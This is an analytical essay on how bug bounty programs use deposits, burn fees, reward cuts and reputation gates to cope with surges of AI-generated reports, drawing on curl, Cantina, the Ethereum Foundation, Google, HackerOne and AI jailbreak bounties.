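A burn fee F is lost whatever the program decides, so the expected profit is pB − c − F, and the break-even probability is:

p* = (c + F) / B

With no deposit or fee, both formulas reduce to c/B. If a report took $100 worth of someone's time, it was worth sending to a $500 bounty only if it had at least a 20% chance of success. The labor of writing therefore worked like a burn fee. When a model does the writing, c is close to zero, so even a report with almost no chance of success is worth sending.

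The table assumes that writing is free (c = 0) and that every unpaid report forfeits its deposit (k = 1).

| Bounty | Break-even with a $100 deposit | Break-even with a $100 burn fee | Deposit for a 10% cut-off | Burn fee for a 10% cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 16.7% | 20% | $56 | $50 |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 2% | $556 | $500 |
| $50,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | $5,556 | $5,000 |

Cohen's $100 deposit is a serious filter on a $500 bounty. A sender with a 5% chance of payment, about curl's validity rate in mid-2025, would lose money on average if the deposit were more than $26.

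A $100 deposit does very little to deter bad reports when the bounty is $50,000, which is what OpenAI pays for a universal biology jailbreak. A sender with a 1 in 200 chance of winning the bounty expects $250 in reward and $99.50 in lost deposits, for a profit of about $150 per report. Two hundred such reports would earn about $30,000 on average, and the program would have to review about 199 worthless reports for each one it pays for. Deterring everyone with less than a 10% chance would require a deposit of $5,556.

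At the same cut-off, a deposit costs good reporters much less than a burn fee. On the $50,000 bounty, someone with a 10% chance of payment expects to lose $5,000 under either. Someone with a 90% chance expects to lose $556 under the deposit, but $5,000 under the burn fee. Like education in Spence's example, the deposit costs better reporters less than worse ones. The burn fee costs both the same, so it separates them only because better reporters expect to gain more.

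In all of these formulas, p is the chance of being paid, which can be much lower than the chance of being right. A researcher may be certain that a flaw is real and still expect a 50% chance that someone else has already reported it. Another may have a jailbreak that gets dangerous answers to six questions out of ten, but expect only a 5% chance that the company will accept it as universal. A 10% cut-off would exclude that jailbreak along with the junk reports, even though the company might well want to know about it.

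### Junk that pays for its own review

A deposit that fails to deter a bad report can still pay for someone to read it. Suppose triage takes 20 minutes and a reviewer costs $150 an hour, so each report costs $50 to check. If 5% of reports are valid and the rest forfeit a $100 deposit, the program collects an average of $95 per submission. It could accept reports with a one-in-200 chance of earning its $50,000 bounty and still cover the reviewer's wages. The $5 deposit in Decred's *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026) would pay for two minutes of the reviewer's time.

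Checking a biology jailbreak costs more. If a specialist needs five hours at $200 an hour, a $100 deposit covers a tenth of the $1,000 review. Money also helps only if it can pay for more reviewing. A company can hire another triager, but a volunteer maintainer with one free evening a week can't use $95 to get more free time.

A program that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject reports. Loder and colleagues found that a self-interested recipient may set the bond too high and shut out messages that would have been worth sending. Cohen warns that a scammer could open a bounty on a fake project full of security holes, collect the deposits and never pay. A commenter on Cohen's post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. That would remove most of the temptation to abuse them, but the program could no longer use them to pay reviewers. Burning the fee has the same benefit and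 drawback, and the Ethereum Foundation charges a nonrefundable burn fee.

### Reporters who misjudge the odds or cannot afford the stake

The formulas assume that reporters know their chances of earning the bounty. Loder and colleagues make the same assumption about email, where it is reasonable because advertisers know they are sending advertisements. But a beginner whose language model describes a critical vulnerability may not know that the vulnerability is imaginary. On a $500 bounty with a $100 deposit, a beginner who believes the report has a 90% chance expects to make $440. If the real chance is 5%, the beginner loses $70 on average. People who keep sending reports will notice their losses, but a deposit does little to stop a steady supply of newcomers from each making the mistake once.

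A submission cost can also turn away people who judge their odds correctly. For a student, $100 may be a month's spare money, but a company collecting triage verdicts to train its own AI, as Bugcrowd suspected some of its reporters were doing, can treat it as the price of a data point. Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) describes the same problem in education, where the people who lose most from employers' reliance on schooling are the talented ones for whom schooling is expensive, for instance because their families are poor.

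Risk aversion makes this worse as the stake grows. Economists often assume that people value each doubling of their wealth equally. On that assumption, a reporter with $100,000 in savings would stake $5,556 for a chance at $50,000 if the probability of winning were at least 12%, close to the intended cut-off of 10%. A reporter with $6,000 would need a probability of 54%, because losing would wipe out nearly all their savings. The program would therefore impose a much higher cut-off on poorer reporters, even when their reports were just as good.

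### Refunding honest mistakes

A program can protect careful reporters by returning the deposit when a report is wrong but sincere. Cohen recommends generous refunds for anyone "at all earnest", and Decred may refund a rejected report if the reporter acted in good faith and followed the rules. Refunds lower k in the formula. If the program returns nine out of ten deposits on unpaid reports, k is 0.1, and the break-even probability for a $100 deposit on a $500 bounty drops from 16.7% to 2%.

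Refunds do less harm if they go mostly to careful reporters. Suppose careful reporters lose their deposits on 10% of their unpaid reports and careless ones on 90%. Careful reporters then break even when 2% of their reports are paid, and careless ones when 15% are, which is better than a single cut-off for both. But someone has to read each rejected report and judge whether its author was careful. The deposit was supposed to save that work, and language models have made the judgment harder, because a model can write an apology and a plausible account of the sender's testing as easily as it can write the report. Cohen expects arguments about who was earnest, and would fall back on a fee that the program returns only at its own discretion.

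The deposit still saves the program the time it would have spent reviewing the reports that the deposit deters. For the reports it receives, the program can make the refund depend on something quicker to check than sincerity, such as whether the proof of concept runs. For software, that check may take a few minutes. But if a jailbreak works one time in ten, the program would need to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, so a reporter who lost $5,556 after three failed runs would have good reason to object.

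## Deposits and fees in practice

Cryptocurrency projects run nearly all the programs that charge reporters. Their reporters tend to have digital wallets already, and the projects are used to taking payments online. No AI safety bounty appears to charge.

### Cantina's refundable deposits

The platform Cantina, which hosts bounties for cryptocurrency projects, introduced refundable deposits in October 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025). Each project decides whether to require a deposit and how much it should be. Before submitting, a reporter must add at least that amount to an account balance through the payment company Stripe. Cantina returns the deposit if the report is valid, out of scope, or an honest mistake, and keeps it if the report is "low-effort or AI-generated".

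Either a triager or the project can mark a report as spam, according to Cantina's *Bug Bounty Finding Statuses*. Reporters can ask for mediation if they disagree with a rejection or a duplicate verdict, but the published mediation procedure does not mention spam verdicts, which are the ones that cost reporters money.

The term "AI-generated" makes it unclear whether honest reporters who use a model will get their deposits back. Someone who sends a valid AI-written report will, but someone who sends a careful but mistaken one might not. An earlier version of the rules, Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, required reporters to pay in USDC, a digital dollar, and said they could lose the deposit for deliberately exaggerating a flaw's severity. Cantina still gives exaggeration as a reason for charging deposits, but its current examples of forfeited deposits don't include it.

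Cantina's pages for *Uniswap*, *Polymarket*, *Reserve Protocol Bug Bounty*, *dYdX Bug Bounty*, *Robinhood* and *Ondo Perps* list deposits of $5 to $100. The table shows the break-even probability for each program, assuming that writing a report costs nothing and that submitters lose the deposit on every unpaid report. The rewards shown are the maximums for the lowest and highest severity levels in each program's headline list.

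| Program | Deposit | Lowest-level reward | Break-even | Top reward | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | $5 | $1,000 | 1 in 200 | $5 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ondo Perps | $20 | $1,000 | 1 in 50 | $1.5 million | 1 in 75,000 |
| dYdX | $30 | $5,000 | 1 in 170 | $1 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| Robinhood | $30 | $5,000 | 1 in 170 | $1 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| Uniswap | $50 | $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $15.5 million | 1 in 310,000 |
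| Reserve | $100 | $1,000 | 1 in 11 | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Reserve's deposit is the only one here that should deter many submissions with a low chance of earning a small reward. Someone with a 5% chance at its $1,000 reward would, on average, gain $50 and lose $95. At Polymarket, the same person would gain $50 and lose less than $5 on average.

Deposits barely reduce a sender's expected profit at the top reward levels. A sender with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning dYdX's $1 million reward would expect to make about $970 per report. But they would lose about $30,000 in deposits, on average, before the first win, so they would need enough money to keep submitting until then.

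Refunds weaken the deposits further. If Reserve returned nine out of ten deposits on unpaid reports, the break-even probability for its $1,000 reward would drop from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 100. The deposit would then mainly deter people who expect a triager to recognize their reports as spam.

Neither Cantina nor these projects appear to have published report volumes or validity rates from before and after a deposit was introduced. The running totals on the bounty pages are a poor substitute, and they do not consistently fall as deposits rise. Reserve had received 145 reports since March 2026, while Polymarket, with the smallest deposit, had received 1,110 since April. However, Ondo Perps, with a $20 deposit, had received only 67 since June, while dYdX, with a $30 deposit, had received 644 since May. Cantina's own bounty required no deposit and drew 287 reports from July 2024 until it moved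 to another site. Differences in how well known the targets are and how much of each is in scope could explain all of these numbers.

Projects seem to want deposits. In late 2025, two of the first ten bounties on Cantina's *Opportunities* page required one. That rose to seven on the list from about May 2026 and nine on the autumn list. Some of the change comes from new programs, but Euler and Morpho added deposits to programs that had been running without them. Over the same period, the number of researchers on the platform grew from 10,197 to 25,148, so deposits have not stopped people from signing up.

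Other platforms are stricter. Under HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, some programs charge a fee for each report and refund it only if the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid one, so an honest mistake costs as much as spam. HackenProof never refunds fees for its audits, which are time-limited contests to find flaws in a project's code. One such contest in June and July 2026 still drew 1,127 submissions from 196 people, almost six each. Under its *Platform Rules*, Sherlock does not return the deposit for a bug that is publicly known or comes from an earlier audit. Reporters can check for public bugs before they submit, so that rule punishes carelessness more than bad luck.

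### Burning the fee at Ethereum and Firedancer

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, requires payment before it accepts a report. Its form shows an amount of ether, the blockchain's currency, and a time limit. The form unlocks after the reporter sends that amount in a transaction that destroys it. The foundation aims to reply within seven working days, but if the report is out of scope or has no proof of concept, the reporter gets neither a refund nor a reply.

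The Ethereum Foundation calls the burn "small" in its public guidance and gives no figure. Its bounty page lists rewards from up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw to up to $1 million for a critical one. If the burn were $20, a reporter would break even with a 1% chance at $2,000 or a 0.002% chance at $1 million. Deterring everyone with less than a 10% chance at $2,000 would take a $200 burn, which most people wouldn't consider small. The foundation's proof requirement probably filters reports more than the burn does, since anyone reporting a client or protocol bug has to demonstrate the attack from end to end, usually on a private test network.

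Firedancer, a program for running the Solana blockchain, has had a similar rule since October 2026. Reporters must burn 1 SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. The break-even probability is therefore one divided by the reward's value in SOL, which is 2% for a reward worth 50 SOL and 0.1% for one worth 1,000 SOL.

Duplicates make this a worse deal for reporters. Suppose ten researchers run the same AI tool, find the same real flaw and report it in the same week. All ten burn 1 SOL, and only one gets paid. If each is equally likely to be first, reporting is worthwhile only if the reward is more than 10 SOL. Firedancer's bounty on Immunefi had put the risk of duplicates on the team, which had to prove that a report was a duplicate or else treat it as valid. Under the burn rule, reporters bear that risk, and they usually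 cannot tell whether someone else has already reported the flaw.

The Ethereum Foundation and Firedancer do not appear to have published before-and-after figures either.

### Cohen's case for a deposit

Cohen argues for a $100 deposit because engineers at his company have spent a lot of time on worthless reports. Bounty platforms filter well, he writes, but they have to forward reports that need specialist knowledge. He assumes that many senders have trained models to find flaws and built their own filters. He doesn't object to this use of AI, but he complains that the program bears the whole burden when those filters let through a false report.

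A deposit would give senders who use automated systems a reason to filter harder. Suppose a sender's system produces 100 possible findings and estimates the chance that each will earn a $1,000 bounty. If submitting is free, the sender may as well submit all 100. If the sender loses a $100 deposit on every unpaid report, they should hold back any finding with less than about a 9% chance, which moves some of the filtering from the program's engineers to the sender's system.

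Cohen expected the idea to upset people, because bounties have traditionally been free to enter. He named several of the problems but gave few details on how to solve them.

The fake-program scam Cohen warns of works only if the program receives the deposits. It fails if a trusted platform holds them, as Cantina does, or if reporters burn them.

**Disputes over whether an error was honest.** Cohen thinks his fallback, a discretionary refund, would be legal if the program made the policy clear in advance. That would settle who decides, but reporters would still resent losing money for an honest error. HackenProof's rule is easier to apply because a triager only has to know whether the report earned a bounty or was a valid duplicate, but it also makes reporters lose money for honest errors.

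Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) point out in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that deposits are harder on researchers without conventional banking. Accepting cryptocurrency helps some of them but excludes others who have never used it. Accepting several kinds of payment would reduce this problem, but it would not help someone who cannot spare $100.

**Sanctions and tax.** A bounty program with free submissions has to deal with sanctions and tax rules only when it pays someone. Reserve, for instance, asks for tax forms only after it has confirmed a report, and only from people who receive $600 or more. A program that takes deposits handles money from everyone who submits, so it or its payment company may have to check all of them against sanctions lists. The Ethereum Foundation cannot pay people in sanctioned countries. A researcher there who finds a flaw would have to burn money to report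 it, with no chance of being paid, whereas a free form would take only time. The foundation accepts pseudonymous reports and will donate a reward to charity without asking for identification, but the reporter still doesn't get the burned money back.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg agreed that a refundable fee would probably slow bad reports to curl significantly. But he considered a fee rather hostile for an open-source project that aims to be as accessible as possible, and he did not want to manage money. A volunteer who reports a flaw in free software is already doing its users a favor. The objection is weaker for a large company that pays its reviewers and sells its product.

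Curl's figures also show how hard it is to set the deposit amount. By mid-2025 the project had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. At that year's validity rate of about 5%, a sender with average odds could expect to gain $55 per report, so the deposit would have had to be nearly $60 for that sender to expect to lose money. One commenter on Stenberg's post suggested $25 and calculated that a reviewer who rejected two bad reports an hour would bring in $50 an hour. But Stenberg had written that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, so $25 would come to less than $17 per person-hour.

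### Where the forfeited money goes

A program saves money whenever it wrongly rejects a valid report. If the bounty is $1,000, also keeping a $100 deposit raises the gain to $1,100, which is a small extra temptation. The deposit adds a greater temptation when a report is wrong but sincere. The program owes that reporter no bounty, so the $100 deposit is its only financial reason to call the report spam.

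Cantina keeps forfeited deposits rather than passing them to the project, according to Oyama and colleagues. This gives the platform, but not the project, a financial reason to call an honest mistake spam, and triagers can apply that label. However, deposits are $5 to $100 a report, so Cantina would probably lose more from a reputation for taking them unfairly than it could gain.

A burn fee removes the program's temptation to reject reports in order to keep the deposits, and it prevents arguments about refunds. But a program that doesn't have to justify keeping a deposit can discard reports without explanation, and reporters then learn nothing from their mistakes.

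Giving forfeited deposits to charity, as a commenter on Cohen's post suggested, also removes the temptation. Careful reporters still get their money back, though someone has to decide who was careful. A large AI company would hardly miss the income, so donating it would suit the company better than keeping it.

Another proposal from the comments on Stenberg's post is to put forfeited fees in a pot for the next person who submits a valid report. That also removes the program's incentive to reject reports, but it makes the fee a weaker deterrent to invalid ones. With a $100 fee and a 5% validity rate, the pot would average $1,900 per valid report. A $500 bounty would in effect become $2,400, and the break-even probability would fall from 16.7% to 4%, so senders with a 5% chance could again expect to profit.

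### What a deposit would do to jailbreak reports

A flat deposit would suit AI safety bounties badly because their rewards vary so much. A $100 deposit would hardly affect people hoping for OpenAI's $50,000 biology prize. But in OpenAI's public program, a researcher expecting the $250 minimum reward would need a 29% chance of success to break even, so the deposit would drive away researchers with modest but plausible findings about AI agents.

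A program could instead set the deposit as a percentage of the reward the reporter claims. A 10% deposit would be $25 on a $250 claim and $5,000 on a $50,000 one, and the break-even probability would be about 9% for both. A percentage deposit would also discourage reporters from exaggerating severity, which Cantina has tried to do with its flat deposits. But few independent researchers could put up $5,000, and fewer would do it when the verdict depends on a reviewer's judgment of whether a jailbreak is universal.

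Collecting deposits or fees would also require new arrangements. People who are good at jailbreaking chatbots are less likely to have a cryptocurrency wallet than people who look for flaws in blockchain software. Anthropic runs its cyber jailbreak program on HackerOne, which had no system for charging reporters when Stenberg looked into it in 2025. HackerOne has since responded to record volume in other ways, which according to Lee include requiring identity verification for bounty submissions and giving customers more control over volume.

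The more serious risk is that deterred reporters will take their findings elsewhere. A commenter on Stenberg's post warned that a fee would encourage people to publish their findings, or to sell them on the black market to recover the money. Jailbreaks are especially easy to publish because they may be only a few paragraphs of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that answers six of ten forbidden biology questions and sees a 5% chance of getting the $50,000. With a $5,000 deposit, submitting it would earn $2,500 on average and cost $4,750 on average. Posting it online would cost nothing and might win the researcher followers.

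Oyama and colleagues model part of this risk mathematically as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same flaws. Only the researchers face deposits and other entry costs. When these costs drive researchers away, the company has fewer reports to check, but attackers find more of the serious flaws first. Entry costs are most likely to hurt the companies that would lose most from an attack, which should concern anyone running a biology bounty. In the model, however, every entry cost drives away expert researchers. A deposit that mostly drove away people with fabricated reports would do less damage than the model predicts.

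### Free channels and waivers

A program can charge people who seek a reward and still accept other reports for free. One commenter on Stenberg's post proposed a checkbox for requesting a bounty, with a fee only for people who tick it and have no valid report on record. Some organizations already have an unpaid channel. The blockchain company Consensys accepts reports by email but does not pay for them, according to its *Bug Bounty Program*. ZCG, a grants program for the cryptocurrency Zcash, closed its bounty because of duplicate and speculative reports but kept its private disclosure process open.

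A free channel for jailbreak reports would let a researcher with six answers out of ten submit them. Anthropic already has an email address for jailbreak reports that could serve as this channel. The company would have to resist paying for the best reports, because if it paid regularly, researchers would treat the address as a bounty without a deposit.

Someone still has to read the reports that come through a free channel. Reports to curl kept increasing after it stopped paying for them, and Stenberg noted that many people who sent bad ones sincerely thought they were helping. A company could read the paid queue first and check the free one more lightly. This is reasonable if most people who are confident in their findings pay the deposit, but riskier if the most dangerous jailbreak comes from someone who cannot afford it or doesn't want the bounty.

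Fee waivers can help, depending on who gets them. HackenProof's *Hacken Web & Apps* program, now paused, charged $5. HackenProof lets researchers in its top 100 ask for credit to cover a fee when they have an urgent issue. Those researchers have shown that their reports are worth reading, but they are also the least likely to be short of money. A permanent waiver would be easy to abuse, because someone could earn it with one real finding and then send many fabricated ones for free. It would have to lapse when the quality of the person's reports fell.

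Newcomers need a waiver more, but it is harder to give them one safely. If a program let every new reporter submit one report for free, a thousand new accounts could take up 333 hours of triage at 20 minutes per report. This waiver works only if opening another account is difficult. It already is in the biology bounties, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose who can take part. They could waive a deposit for everyone they admit and lose little filtering, so a deposit might be worth its drawbacks mainly in open programs.

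## Cutting, pausing or reshaping the reward

A program that doesn't want to handle reporters' money can instead change how much it pays them. Without a deposit or fee, a reporter's break-even probability of payment is c/B, where c is the cost of preparing a report and B is the bounty. Halving the bounty therefore doubles the probability of payment a reporter needs to break even. How much that matters depends on c, which is tiny for some reporters and large for others. The costs in this table are invented.

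| Reporter | Cost of the report | Break-even at $10,000 | Break-even at $5,000 | Break-even at $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a model's first answer | $1 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Spends an afternoon checking it | $200 | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| Works for 40 hours at $75 an hour | $3,000 | 30% | 60% | Never worthwhile |

Cutting the reward from $10,000 to $500 drives out experts but hardly affects people who send a model's first answer. Only a reward of about zero removes the careless sender's financial motive, and it removes everyone else's too. A cut works better alongside a deposit. If a report takes no effort to write and every unpaid report forfeits $100, halving a $1,000 bounty raises the probability of payment needed to break even from 9% to 17%.

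Many people also report flaws for reasons other than money. In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng used HackerOne data to estimate that a 1% increase in the bounty raises the number of valid reports by 0.1% to 0.2% for the median program, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. At those values, halving a bounty would reduce valid reports by 7% to 13%, and doubling it would increase them by 7% to 15%. The estimate predates language models that can write a report. It also covers only valid reports, so it doesn't show how many bad ones a cut would prevent, and it can't be extrapolated to a reward of zero.

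### How curl stopped paying

Curl is the best-documented case of a program that cut its reward to zero. It started its main bounty in April 2019 and offered from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund on HackerOne supported by software companies, paid the rewards. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 each, and called the program quite successful.

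In earlier years, a little over 15% of reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed fabricated AI reports, worse reports from people, and reporters who argued at length that a finding was critical but rarely helped fix anything.

Stenberg tried milder measures first, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of his talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM. A new form asked reporters to disclose any use of AI, but after three or four honest answers, reporters stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open another account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

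Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. In a policy document quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. But when HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, it found that reports to curl had risen sharply over four quarters while reports to the others had stayed flat or fallen slightly. If money alone had caused the increase, those programs should have had one too. Stenberg didn't know why curl was different.

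Payments ended on January 31, 2026. Curl also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws through GitHub, partly to make the change obvious.

### More reports, and better ones

The early signs were mixed. On February 4, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", as Brockmeier reports. Eight days later, he wrote that fewer reports were coming in, but that some fabricated ones had already reached the new inbox (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*). By February 25, the inflow had "dried out substantially", according to his post *curl security moves again*. He thought the move to GitHub might be partly responsible, or that the people sending junk might not have found the new address yet.

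GitHub didn't suit curl well. For example, the team couldn't publish invalid reports there or label them for its statistics. On March 1, curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

Reports then came in faster than ever. By mid-April, curl was getting one every 20 hours on average, or more than eight a week (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). In the first half of 2025 it had received about two a week. The confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, and by autumn Stenberg was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality". By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the 87 the bounty had produced in nearly seven years, though the 2026 count includes vulnerabilities from every source.

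### Why curl's recovery is weak evidence

Stenberg doesn't claim that curl's reports improved because removing the money drove away careless senders. When someone on social media asked him what curl had done to improve its reports, he answered, as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other projects had seen the same improvement in the same months. A project can also get a flood of bad reports without offering a reward. At FOSDEM, an audience member told Stenberg that their project had never had a bounty but that its security reports had risen by 600%.

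Ending payments may still have helped curl. Its validity rate roughly tripled from its 2025 level, while HackerOne's average, as Rice reported, held steady at about 25% through March. If better tools were the whole explanation, the average should have risen too. But the comparison is rough, because HackerOne's average covers very different kinds of software and curl's rate had been so low that it had more room to recover.

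Curl also didn't receive fewer unconfirmed reports. Suppose it received 100 reports over some period in 2025, of which 5 were confirmed and 95 were not. At the spring 2026 pace, it would receive 200 reports in a period of the same length, with about 31 confirmed and 169 not. Many of the 169 would still be useful, since Stenberg says about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026 described ordinary bugs. That would account for 86 of the 169, leaving roughly 83 that identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug, submitted by people with no prospect of payment.

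February comes closest to isolating the effect of ending payments, because curl had stopped paying and the better reports had not yet arrived. But curl also changed platforms on the day it stopped paying. The unfamiliar platform may have kept some people away, since reports surged after curl returned to HackerOne, but the tools were also improving in March, which may explain some of the surge.

Curl's experience is better evidence on whether skilled researchers would stop reporting without a reward. In 2025 Stenberg expected to lose some professionals if he dropped it. He may have, but curl still received real findings in record numbers. It is not known how many more there would have been with a bounty.

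### Closing the door for a month

Ending payments did not reduce the work of handling valid reports. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Curl then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July.

Closing the inbox is a crude filter because it blocks reports of critical flaws along with fabricated ones. Stenberg considered the month a success. One person emailed him a report anyway, which he ignored. There were no emergencies, paying support customers kept their service, and the maintainers worked on features again. He conceded that reports might have piled up, with more duplicates than usual, and that it was too early to rule out that attackers had benefited.

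That autumn, someone reported a high-severity flaw, curl's first since 2023. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If the finder had been ready to report it in July, they would have had to wait until August.

In late October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He reckons that more than 90% of recent reports were below high severity.

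### A bounty with too many valid findings

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026. It had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. In its notice, the program said that AI was expanding vulnerability discovery and that the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them had shifted.

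The program paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and announced, so false reports were probably not its main problem. But it paid little for the maintainers' filtering. The finder received 80% of each award and the project 20%, or $200 of a $1,000 award. At curl in 2025, about one report in 20 was valid, and each report, valid or not, took at least three people half an hour. At that rate, a project would spend 30 hours on reports for each valid finding, so $200 would come to less than $7 an hour, before any work on the fix. A larger share for the project would pay for more of this work, if the maintainers had time for it.

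The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, which had no budget of its own for them (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). The project still accepts reports through HackerOne. Node.js is a better test of the effect of money than curl, because it lost its rewards for reasons unrelated to its own queue and stayed on the same platform. Comparing its report counts before and after the change with those of programs that kept paying would give better evidence of that effect than anything curl has published.

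### Google and GitHub pay less for the ordinary finding

Google cut the rewards for its open-source software in stages. The program, which covers projects such as the Go programming language, began in 2022. In March 2026, Google's engineers wrote that AI-generated reports were flooding it, some of them hallucinated and others describing real coding errors with little effect on security. Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, describes what followed:

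- In March, Google began requiring stronger proof for reports of memory corruption in its two most important groups of projects.
- In April, it stopped offering either money or credit for product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the code itself, in standard and low-priority projects.
- On October 1, it suspended product vulnerability reports for every project.

Google said it suspended its open-source bug bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It calls the suspension temporary and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027.

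The earlier changes evidently didn't do enough, but they had left gaps. The proof rule covered only one class of flaw, so a sender could still submit a speculative report of another kind in the hope of earning up to $7,500. Google still pays $500 to $31,337 for supply-chain reports, which concern how it builds and distributes the software. A typical example is an exposed password for publishing packages, which a reviewer can check quickly.

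Google has also pointed researchers to a program that pays $100 to $15,000 for patches, but only after a patch has been in a project for a month without anyone reverting it. This addresses the shortage that the Internet Bug Bounty described, because the reporter does some of the repair work. Maintainers still have to review the patch. In the batch curl received from Anthropic's scanner, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes still took human effort.

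Google lowered the standard rewards for Chrome because AI tools had made detailed but low-value reports easier to produce. It raised the top reward for Android to $1.5 million, for dangerous flaws that are especially hard for AI to find. Google expects its total payouts to rise in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, so it is changing what it pays for more than trying to save money.

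GitHub made a similar change in July, lowering its public rewards and keeping high ones for researchers with a record of good findings (GitHub 2026). In the upper tier, a low-severity flaw earns $1,000, a medium one $7,500, a high one $20,000 and a critical one at least $30,000. Seven low-severity findings pay less than one medium one, which gives researchers a reason to work on one difficult target instead of collecting easy flaws.

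A steep reward scale can also encourage people to overstate severity and submit reports that are unlikely to win. Stenberg called curl's $10,000 maximum a "pipe dream" that led people to label every report critical. With a top reward of $1.5 million, a report with a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning it is worth $15 on average, which may well be more than it cost to generate. Google requires concise, reproducible reports with a clear proof of concept for the new rewards, which is probably necessary when the top reward is so large.

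### Larger prizes for jailbreaks

AI companies have mostly been raising their top rewards. OpenAI doubled its biology prize to $50,000 in July 2026. In November it raised its maximum bounty for security flaws to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

The increase in the biology reward makes sense under the break-even formula. Suppose a specialist expects to need 200 hours to build a universal jailbreak and values each hour at $75, or $15,000 in total. At the old reward of $25,000, the attempt was worthwhile only with at least a 60% chance of success. At $50,000, 30% is enough. Because OpenAI chooses who may take part, the larger reward doesn't also attract thousands of strangers with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, as it could in an open program.

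It is hard to predict how many more jailbreaks the extra money will produce. Sridhar and Ng's estimate would suggest 7% to 15%, but it comes from software bounties before AI, in programs that already had a steady supply of valid reports. Participants in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge earned about $15 per hour on average, so many of them must have had other reasons to take part.

Those other reasons are weaker in the private biology programs. Someone who reports a flaw in curl gets a public advisory that names them, which helps explain why people still report flaws for free. The biology programs' nondisclosure agreements remove much of that benefit, so money has to make up for it. A biology bounty that followed curl and stopped paying would probably lose more of its skilled reporters than curl did.

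The greater danger in open AI safety programs is a reward that is too low. Ten hours of careful testing at $75 an hour costs $750, three times the $250 minimum in OpenAI's public program. A researcher who expects the minimum can't recover the cost of that testing, while someone who generates submissions with a script can still break even.

Google's idea of paying for repairs is hard to apply to jailbreaks. An outsider can write a patch for open-source code, but can't retrain a company's private classifier. The nearest equivalent might be a bonus for a small set of examples that helps the company block a whole family of attacks.

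Closing the inbox for a month would be riskier for an AI company than it was for curl, because a jailbreak already posted online keeps working until the company learns of it and responds. A company with too many reports could suspend payments but keep accepting submissions, as Node.js has done.

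## Reputation gates, report caps and identity checks

Changing the reward affects every reporter, including those whose reports are usually valid. A reputation gate limits or bars only reporters with a short or poor record of valid reports, so it needs a way to score reporters.

### How one rejected report moves a score

HackerOne's Signal score is the average reputation points a reporter has earned per report (7 for resolved, 0 for informative, −5 for "not applicable" and −10 for spam). A program can require a minimum Signal, and HackerOne gives reporters below it a limited number of trial reports.

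The table shows what one rejection does to four accounts.

| Record so far | Signal | After one "not applicable" | After one "spam" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reports | None | −5 | −10 |
| 1 resolved | 7 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 5 resolved, 5 informative | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 50 resolved, 50 informative | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Suppose a program requires a Signal of at least 1. A newcomer whose first report is closed as not applicable is shut out, while the same verdict would barely change the Signal of someone with a hundred reports. One resolved report would raise the newcomer's Signal to 1, but they would have to submit it as a trial report or to a program with no minimum.

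A reporter's Signal depends heavily on how triagers label unconfirmed reports. To reach a Signal of 1, a reporter needs one resolved report in seven if the rest close as informative, but one in two if the rest close as not applicable. Two reporters with the same validity rate can therefore get different results, one passing the gate and the other failing, because one program is stricter about what it labels informative.

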